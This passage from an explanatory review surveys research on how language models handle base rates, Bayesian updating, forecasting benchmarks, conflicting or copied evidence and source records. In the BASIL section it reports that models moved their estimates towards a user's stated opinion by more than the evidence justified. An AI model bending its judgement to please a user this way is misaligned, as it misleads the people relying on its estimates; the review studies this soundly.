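| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

A total weight of two flips means that a model mostly repeats what it has just seen, though Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight and conclude that the models' main fault is a poor prior. Some forgetting was sensible because the coin changed halfway through. For a stable base rate, forgetting this much would be a serious fault, because 300 successes in 400 trials would carry hardly more weight than 3 in 4.

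Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested updating in ordinary language. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), one example has a speaker whose favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and who then mentions a liking for social observers. The researchers measured how likely the model thought each author was before and after this remark. They also measured how likely the remark was if the favourite author was Austen, and if it was Shakespeare. In logarithms, Bayes' rule requires

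$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two authors and *x* is the remark. All the probabilities come from the model, so the test measures whether its beliefs fit together, and they can do so without being correct.

Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between observed and expected updates rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Every model updated too little, however. For Llama 3.1 8B, the observed update was on average 0.46 times the expected one. A model that updated this way on the medical test would treat the likelihood ratio of 9 as 9^0.46, or about 2.7, and would raise the probability of disease from 2% to only about 5%. Roughly a quarter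 of Llama's updates also went in the wrong direction.

Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of a whole sentence is a noisy measure of how well it fits a hypothesis, and noise in the expected updates flattens the measured relationship between expected and actual updates. Imran and colleagues found a larger shortfall when the evidence was improbable text. They tested only models that had not been trained as assistants, all much smaller than today's leading models.

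### Base rates about people

Using a base rate can be accurate and still seem unfair, for example when the base rate concerns men and women. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) took a set of experiments originally done on people and repeated them on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The researchers ask the model for the probability that the man is the doctor, tell it that one of the two recently performed surgery, and ask again. They also ask what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the answer that follows from the model's own figures.

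Both models used the base rate at the start. Claude's median estimate that the man was the doctor was about 67%, and GPT-4o's was 73%. After the models were told about the surgery, their estimates moved close to what their own figures implied. But in at least 99% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. On that assumption, whoever performed surgery must be the doctor, and the posterior is 100% whatever the prior was. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well the models weigh a base rate against inconclusive evidence.

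The wording around the question also mattered. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when it gave the shares of doctors and nurses first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last.

In a second experiment, each model completed a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, it read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this opinion was, from 1 to 7. People's median ratings ranged from 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. In an earlier pilot study, Claude also gave Person X no money in an imaginary sharing game, but gave 15 cents to someone who thought the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors.

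Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of base rate. But Person X is wrong by the models' own figures. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors, so they are equally likely to be doctors. In the pilot study, both models chose "equally likely" every time.

Allowing for some exceptions doesn't change this much. Suppose 40% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, and the prior probability of being a doctor was 70% for the man and 30% for the woman. Bayes' rule then gives 98.9% for the man and 94.5% for the woman, so Person X is right, but the difference is only a few points. A low rating for accuracy is therefore defensible. Bayes' rule can't settle whether it is unfair to say such a thing, because that is a moral question.

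The same kind of check works where nobody knows the right answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applied it to how a negotiation will end, whether an action is moral and whether it is acceptable in a given culture. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, and gives a piece of evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome will occur and a 20% chance if it won't. The model should then raise its estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. If it raises the estimate to 80%, it has overreacted to the evidence by the standard of its own probabilities.

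Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion to the prompt, either the user's or that of an unnamed third person. They found that models shifted their estimates towards the user's view by more than the evidence justified. This usually increased the error of models that already overreacted to evidence, but could by chance reduce the error of models that reacted too little.

### Problems that do not look like Bayes' rule

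Textbook problems are easy to recognize because they state a base rate and the accuracy of a test, then ask for a probability. The best-known examples have been printed many times with their solutions, so a model can answer correctly because it has seen the question before. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for instance, includes the famous question of whether Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The paper lists this question under base-rate neglect, but answering it requires no base rate, since anyone who is both must be a bank teller.

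A better test doesn't tell the model that the problem calls for Bayesian updating. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues used such a test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). A model is asked only to recommend one of three flights to a user. It then sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. A good assistant would start with many possible sets of preferences and drop or downgrade those that don't fit the user's choices.

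Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant about one time in three, which is chance level. After training on that assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on users' actual choices. So the model couldn't do the task before this training, but it was large enough to learn it. Nobody has reported the same test for the current leading models. Their perfect scores on Sun's simple problems don't show whether they would do well on it, because those prompts ask for a probability outright.

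Medical diagnosis is a more realistic example because it requires weighing symptoms against how common each disease is. *MoBayes* (2026) compared a language model working alone with a system that has a separate Bayesian program calculate the probabilities. The language model did much worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases than on the others, while the Bayesian system did about equally well on rare and common diseases. The paper attributes this to the model favouring diseases that appear often in medical texts. If so, the model is using the wrong base rate rather than neglecting base rates, because how often people write about a disease differs from how many people have it.

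But a model that used true base rates would also miss more rare diseases, since it should need stronger evidence before diagnosing one. How much this lowers its score depends on how often rare diseases appear in the test. If a test contains as many rare cases as common ones, ignoring prevalence is a better strategy on the test than it would be in a clinic.

Getting the diagnosis right doesn't prove that a model reasons with probabilities either. *Counting Clues* (2025) ranked possible diagnoses by how often each appears with the patient's symptoms and other details in large collections of text. This simple program could match a language model on exam-style questions.

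### Prompts that ask for a base rate

Forecasting questions rarely state a base rate. If someone was asked in 2024 whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year, they had to think of a reference class themselves, and people often don't mention one when they explain their forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analysed 55,463 written explanations from forecasting tournaments and found causal reasoning in 77% of them but statistical reasoning in only 19%.

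Models might do better if the prompt tells them to use a base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* by comparing 37 instructions with a plain prompt. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) each answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events that came after their training data ended. The table shows how four of the instructions changed the Brier score. A negative change means better forecasts.

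| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Start with a prior and update it by Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the harm from the Bayesian instruction was statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, the first two improvements were 0.019 and 0.016, and both were significant. But that analysis overstates the certainty because it treated four models' answers to the same question as independent, so asking for a base rate may have helped slightly at best.

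The Bayesian instruction did comparatively large damage, raising the Brier score by 0.030. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and the models averaged about 0.216 over all the prompts, so an increase of 0.030 removes most of their advantage over that baseline.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without actually doing it. The forecasts fit this explanation. With the Bayesian instruction they were on average 19.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain prompt, even though the models had no more information. Moving away from 50% wasn't a problem by itself, because forecasts also did so when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, to an average distance of 17.2 points, and accuracy if anything improved.

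Combining instructions had no detectable effect in a second study, which added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Telling the models to start from a base rate and think in terms of 100 similar cases changed the score by −0.004, and telling them to start from a base rate and reason step by step changed it by 0.000. The models had no search tools in either study, so an instruction to use the historical frequency could help only if they remembered it or could estimate it.

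### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions of two kinds. A program generates the *dataset questions* from published series, such as share prices, interest rates and temperatures. The *market questions* come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people estimate the chance of an event or bet on it. Entrants to the main leaderboard can use any tools, including search engines and several models at once.

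Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that forecasters answering market questions see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Their adjusted score on each question is their squared error minus the squared error of the market's price on the due date. If that price was 80% and the event happened, the market's error is 0.2² = 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The adjustment makes it possible to compare people and models that answered different questions.

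For the leaderboard, ForecastBench turns the average adjusted score *s* into an index on which higher is better:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{s + C}\right)$$

Here *C* is the average squared error of the market prices, which was 0.077 in August 2026. Superforecasters, who are proven top forecasters, had an average adjusted score of −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6. The overall score is the average of the results on market and dataset questions.

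| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | about 50 |

The index can change even if nobody's forecasts change. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because newer questions were harder for the markets and *C* rose by more than a third. It would therefore be a mistake to compare an AI's index from one month with the human index from another.

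### The dispute over parity

In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress. It expected the gap to close around November. In July, it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for current information, obtains forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

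Calling the accuracies "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than calling them equal. The test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data fit equal accuracy well, but they also fit a modest lead for either side. The p-values for the xAI and Google systems were about 0.15. The institute notes that the results support parity better than they support an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It mainly objects that the human forecasts are old. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. Good Judgment adds that they worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned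 a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction. A reader of the institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This objection is weaker for a system like Cassi's, which combines several models' forecasts.

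Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts, and with hundreds of entries on the board, some will do well by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 437 were significantly worse than the market price. Of the other 90, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, and chance would produce about two such results even if none of the 90 had an advantage. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was significantly better than the market price.

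Dominus argues that these two results still deserve attention because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is strong for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high, largely on the same questions, so new questions would be a fairer test.

The objection most relevant to reference classes is that the systems may simply copy the market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In the table above, including the price improved ForecastBench's own test models from barely better than always answering 50% to almost as good as the market, but they would have done better by copying the price exactly. Cassi scored 5.7 points higher than it would have by copying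 the displayed price, so copying that price can't explain its whole result, though the system might have looked up a newer one. The superforecasters also had the prices, and some mentioned using them.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, standard models on the forecasting site Metaculus were approaching the accuracy of its users' combined forecast but remained well behind its professional forecasters. Those results exclude specialised systems like Cassi's.

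*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 questions that had been open on the prediction market Polymarket between March and June 2026. The prompts left out market prices, and a search tool returned only news published before each forecast date. Every model did better with the tools than without them, but all did worse than the market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. (Most questions had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.) The researchers had removed questions on which the market was already almost certain of the right answer, so the market's lead on ordinary questions may be larger.

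### What a good forecast shows about reference classes

A forecaster can reach a good probability without choosing a reference class. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its written explanation for one decision, the system gave a market-based tracker and Polymarket's price as its "outside view". Kahneman and Tversky used that term to mean a record of similar cases, whereas a price is other people's conclusion about the case itself. The price may reflect a base rate that some trader worked out, but the system didn't work it out by reading the price.

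One prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructs the model to start from reference classes and base rates, and also to consult existing predictions from Polymarket and Metaculus. This is sensible if the goal is an accurate forecast, but it makes a correct answer poor evidence that the model found a suitable reference class, because the model could have relied on those predictions instead.

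Dataset questions are better evidence that AI systems can *calculate* base rates. One question in the set that Schoenegger and colleagues used was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December. A system with access to past temperatures can count how often the later date was warmer. The Forecasting Research Institute considers models especially well suited to this kind of work. But the question practically determines its reference class, so models don't have to choose between overlapping classes, as they would for Alfred at the rodeo or a company that might go bankrupt.

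One-off events do require choosing a reference class, and Forecast-Dojo comes closest to testing that choice, because its models can search old news and run code to work out frequencies but can't see the market's price. Their forecasts improved as each event drew nearer, most at the dates when more fresh news had come in. Without the tools, they didn't improve. A base rate from past cases would hardly change over those weeks, so the improvement probably came from news about the case itself. The gain from choosing a good reference class at the start is still unmeasured. Measuring it would require changing the frequency in the relevant class, keeping the news about the case the same, and checking whether the forecast moves by the right amount.

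## Does stated confidence follow the evidence a model is given?

Forecasts on live questions change for many reasons at once. To isolate the effect of evidence, researchers keep the question fixed, vary only the accompanying text, and check how the model's confidence changes.

### Helpful, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, started from four assumptions of Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats beliefs as probabilities. Let *H* be a claim and *E* a piece of evidence:

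- *E* confirms *H* if and only if P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*).
- *E* disconfirms *H* if and only if P(*H* | *E*) < P(*H*).
- *E* is irrelevant to *H* if and only if P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*).
- *E*′ confirms *H* more strongly than *E*″ if and only if P(*H* | *E*′) > P(*H* | *E*″).

Kim and colleagues tested 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions (SciQ), trivia (TriviaQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). Each question came with a text that supports the right answer, such as a worked solution to a maths problem. The researchers then altered these texts in five ways. They replaced every sentence with a conflicting one, removed about half the sentences, added contradicting sentences to the original, swapped in the text for a different question, or wrote a text that reaches the right answer by a guess or faulty reasoning.

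The table shows GPT-4o's stated confidence and accuracy, in per cent. For cost reasons, each figure covers only 200 questions.

| Text supplied | SciQ: confidence | SciQ: correct | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 | 92.4 | 24.0 |
| Original evidence | 98.6 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| About half of it | 94.8 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 77.4 |
| Original plus contradicting sentences | 97.7 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
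| Conflicting evidence | 87.5 | 67.5 | 88.3 | 16.5 |
| Evidence for another question | 86.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 | 19.5 |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 90.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 54.0 |

The original evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as the first assumption requires. But on the maths problems, accuracy varied by about 80 points from row to row, while stated confidence varied by only 16. With conflicting evidence, GPT-4o was right 16.5% of the time but stated 88% confidence.

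The conflicting evidence explains little of this overconfidence, since GPT-4o stated 92% confidence and got 24% right even with no evidence. That accuracy is so low for school maths that the model was probably answering without working through the problems.

The 88% is also weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it seems. The disconfirmation assumption concerns one fixed claim, but Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. Suppose GPT-4o first answers "12" with 92% confidence, then reads a faulty solution and answers "15" with 88%. Its stated confidence falls by only 4 points, but the probability of "12" has fallen from 92% to at most 12%, as the assumption requires. A direct test would ask for the probability of "12" both times.

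GPT-3.5's stated confidence on SciQ fell from 85% to 71% when the text it was given belonged to another question, although irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged. It fell only to 83% when the text conflicted with the right answer. Accuracy also fell with the irrelevant text, from 67% to 53%, so the lower confidence correctly reflected the model's lower reliability.

A model is justified in lowering its confidence when new text counts against its answer. Lowering it in response to irrelevant text is a sign of distraction, even if the lower figure happens to match the distracted model's accuracy. Text from another field distracted the models less. When the researchers attached maths solutions to science questions, the results moved back towards those without any evidence, so the models evidently had most trouble with passages that looked relevant but weren't.

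To test the fourth assumption, Kim and colleagues wrote a stronger and a weaker text for each SciQ question. The stronger one cited a reputable institution instead of an anonymous post, gave more detail, was more recent, or described a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation. Stated confidence and sampling agreement were higher with the stronger texts, but token probability did not reliably rise. Accuracy didn't always follow stated confidence, since it was higher with the anonymous posts and the vaguer texts. The experiment shows that stated confidence responds to signs of quality, but because every text contained the right answer, it doesn't test whether a model can use those signs to reject a false claim.

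### Documents that disagree

Chatbots that search the web often find pages that contradict each other. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered with no page, one page, or both pages in either order. The researchers switched reasoning off and measured confidence from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", rather than asking the models to state it. The table shows means over the six models.

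| Pages supplied | Correct | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

When the models were given only the incorrect page, they performed much worse, and their confidence no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they had been instructed to answer from the supplied text, so repeating the incorrect page was partly a matter of following instructions, and this row doesn't measure judgement alone.

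The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because they use the same instructions and the same two pages, and differ only in page order. All six models did better when the correct page came first, although for Qwen3.5-9B the difference was only 2 points and could be chance. Reversing the pages changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B was almost certain of "yes" with the correct page first and almost certain of "no" with the incorrect page first. The order carried no information in this experiment, although some preference for the first page might be sensible in practice because search engines tend to put better pages higher.

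Some loss of confidence is justified when a model is given a correct page and another that contradicts it. Han and colleagues found that average confidence fell by 5 points and accuracy by 9 when the incorrect page came second, and by 6 and 20 points when it came first. Confidence therefore fell by much too little to match the loss of accuracy.

Sometimes the best response to conflicting evidence is to decline to answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. The models had no information about the sources, so they had no reason to favour either table. They could choose "Can't be answered", but most gave this option a probability below 50%. Even models of the same size differed widely, from 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B to 59% for Qwen2.5 32B.

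Evidence can also be correct but incomplete. In the GPT-4o results above, half of a worked solution raised accuracy from 24% to 77% and confidence from 92% to 96%, so the model became much less overconfident. Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that partial evidence can instead make a model more overconfident. The experiment used 160 questions that each require three linked facts, and supplied none, one, two or all three. The main score measures how strongly high confidence is associated with needing a more elaborate search method, and 0.5 means no association. The score rose from 0.613 with no facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three.

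This is weak evidence. Lathkar's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, and with 160 questions a rise of 0.043 could easily be chance. The score also depends on which of two search methods originally gave the better answer, and Lathkar kept that label fixed even when the added facts might have changed the model's answer from wrong to right. The program also treated fewer hedges and more names as signs of confidence, but supplying a fact can add a name to the answer without raising the model's confidence.

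### Why copies should not count twice

Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time, and a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone speaks. One report in its favour raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If a second, equally good witness who has investigated separately agrees, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. In general, two independent reports with accuracy *p* give

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{two reports}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

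If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 80%, because the second witness would have repeated it whether or not the claim was true.

The reports may be identical in both cases. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on their content can give the right probability in both, so a model needs information about where the reports came from.

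This matters for chatbots that read the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked about 19% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the links came from news-agency stories, shared owners or licensed content.

They then showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people. The models could not have known anything about these people beforehand, so the reports were almost the only evidence they had. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true.

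| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had no significant effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise in acceptance from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the model overreacted to the note. Three reprints of one story are worth as much as one report, so its acceptance should have returned to about 64%, but it dropped to zero. The forced choice between true and false exaggerates this drop. When the model could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies, and none after three copies with the note.

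These figures count verdicts rather than measure confidence, and a small change in probability can flip a verdict. The effect also didn't grow steadily, since with ten copies the acceptance rate fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. All four models are much less capable than the current leading models.

### Reports that are partly independent

Two reports from one source are often only partly independent. For instance, two articles about the same press conference share the speaker's mistakes, but each reporter may also make separate ones. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested current models on such cases and asked them for probabilities, so theirs is the most direct test of stated confidence here.

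In each of 2,976 cases, two sources each issue three reports about an unknown yes-or-no fact. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from one source ranges from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (always the same report). The prompt states all of these numbers and the prior probability, so the correct answer follows from Bayes' rule.

The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source as an equivalent number of independent reports. The probabilities assume a prior of 50% and no other evidence. A single report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so a weight of 1.70 multiplies them by 1.86^1.70, or about 2.87, which gives a probability of 74%.

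| Dependence | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Haiku 5.5 overcounted the evidence at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it treated three identical reports almost as if they were independent, which in this example would mean a confidence of about 86% instead of 65%. GPT-6 Luna undercounted the evidence, repeating the prior in more than half of its answers. But Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Shao and colleagues had switched reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

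The two accurate models also had every number they needed. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words. Opus and Sol matched the original answer in 319 and 435 cases, down from all 998. Some error was unavoidable because the words didn't determine an exact probability, and both models still adjusted for the level of dependence. But this version is closer to ordinary use, since readers rarely know how strongly two sources are related.

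A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. This made Opus and Sol worse whenever the reports were at least partly independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. With fully independent errors, it raised their expected Brier score by 0.044. For Haiku, the instruction hurt at the two lower levels of dependence and helped at the two higher ones.

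Models may also have to rely on a source's unverified claim that it is independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claim about where evidence comes from changes the evidence's influence even when nothing in the prompt verifies that claim. Metales and colleagues, however, found that a false note saying copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance by any of the four models they tested.

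### Noticing a source's record and using it

A model may fail to discount a poor source because it doesn't identify the source's record as poor, or because it does but doesn't use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios to separate these two causes. In one test, a source that was right in seven of its last eight reports disagrees with one that was right in only four of eight. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report to support. They then swap the two records and leave everything else unchanged.

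If nothing else favours either report, the one from the source with the better record is more likely to be right. A model that always chose that report would switch its choice after every swap, a change of 100 percentage points. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last column comes from another test, which compares two speakers who relay the same original observation with two who relay separate ones.

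| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choice after the swap (points) | Change with separate origins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 20 |

All six models could tell which source had the better record, but the effect on their choices ranged from none to complete. They also correctly answered at least 97% of the questions about where the reports came from, and this too affected their choices to very different degrees. The sources' records had little effect on the choices of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, but whether the reports had separate origins had a strong effect.

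How much a fact influenced a model also depended on what else was in the scenario. When Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' records, the quality of the evidence and the reports' origins together, GPT-6 Sol's choice followed the records almost entirely, and separate origins shifted it by only 1 point. Repeating a report, which should have no effect, shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices 17 points towards the repeated claim and GPT-6 Sol's 23 points away from it.

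Like the verdicts on copied news, these choices show only which side a model favours. GPT-5.4's confidence might have dropped from 90% to 60% after a swap while its choice stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also didn't set a correct answer for the choices about origins, so a larger number in the last column isn't necessarily better.

A further experiment on three Qwen models changed the prompt without adding evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points, and setting them out as an organised record with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. Filler text of similar length had no such effect, so the model was responding to the content. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the records under any version of the prompt.

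Irrelevant filler alone also reduced the effect of report order on Qwen3.5-27B's choices from 42 points to 16. Without the filler as a control, restating the facts would have seemed to cause an improvement that came mostly from adding text of any kind.

The type of source also affects which claims models favour. The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally favoured claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users. All the sources were fictional, so the models must have been responding to the type of source. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, which is a serious fault if the repetition adds no new observation.

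### How many observations an estimate is worth

When new evidence arrives, an estimate based on 4 trials should move much further than one based on 400.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this idea to measure weight in language models. They gave each model evidence about a coin and then showed it further tosses. They varied the share of heads in the old evidence, *π*, and in the new evidence, *κ*, and fitted the model's final estimate to

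$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

The slope *a* measures how much the old evidence still matters, and *S* measures the influence of the new. With *m* new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

An ideal observer who applies Laplace's formula to 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* = 16 × 4 = 64. This means the observer gives the old evidence the weight of the 64 tosses it contains.

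The models received the old evidence either as a list of every toss or as a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails". Both contain the same information about the coin, so both should have a weight of 64. The researchers asked for the estimate either as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or as the probability that the next toss is heads. An ideal observer would give equivalent answers to both questions.

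In the three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of 64 tosses had between 0.7 and 3.5 times the weight of a summary of 8, depending on the model and the question, even though it described eight times as many tosses. Li and colleagues suggest that a model answering directly uses the proportion in the summary but not the number of tosses. "4 heads and 4 tails" and "32 heads and 32 tails" both give a proportion of 50%, which is enough to produce the model's current estimate.

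Larger models did not weight the evidence more accurately. The table shows how heavily six of the nine open models weighted 64 tosses.

| Model (parameters in billions) | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8) | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 (122) | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
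| Qwen3 (235) | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 (397) | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The errors changed as the models got larger, but they didn't shrink. The models with 27 and 32 billion parameters gave more weight to the number of tosses in a summary, sometimes far too much. The largest model counted the same summary of 64 tosses as 9 tosses under one question and 25 under the other. On average, the weights were wrong by a factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 2.5 in the three largest.

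Such errors could affect assistants that compress long conversations into notes. A summary can preserve the current estimate but make it much easier or harder to change than the full record would. Li and colleagues point out that a constant correction would not fix this, because the error goes in both directions.

Reasoning fixed this problem in the three models tested. Before answering, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. The same 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count, which suggests that the answers depended on the written numbers.

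Proprietary models did better, but their results were mixed. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a summary and the matching record a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight of the matching record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. For all three models, the replies do not show whether the weight comes from the answer itself or from hidden calculation. All of these tests used coin tosses, where the amount of evidence is a single count. Nobody has measured weight this way for medical studies or news reports, where the amount of evidence is much harder to count.

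## Do models report scientific findings with the scope and support they have?

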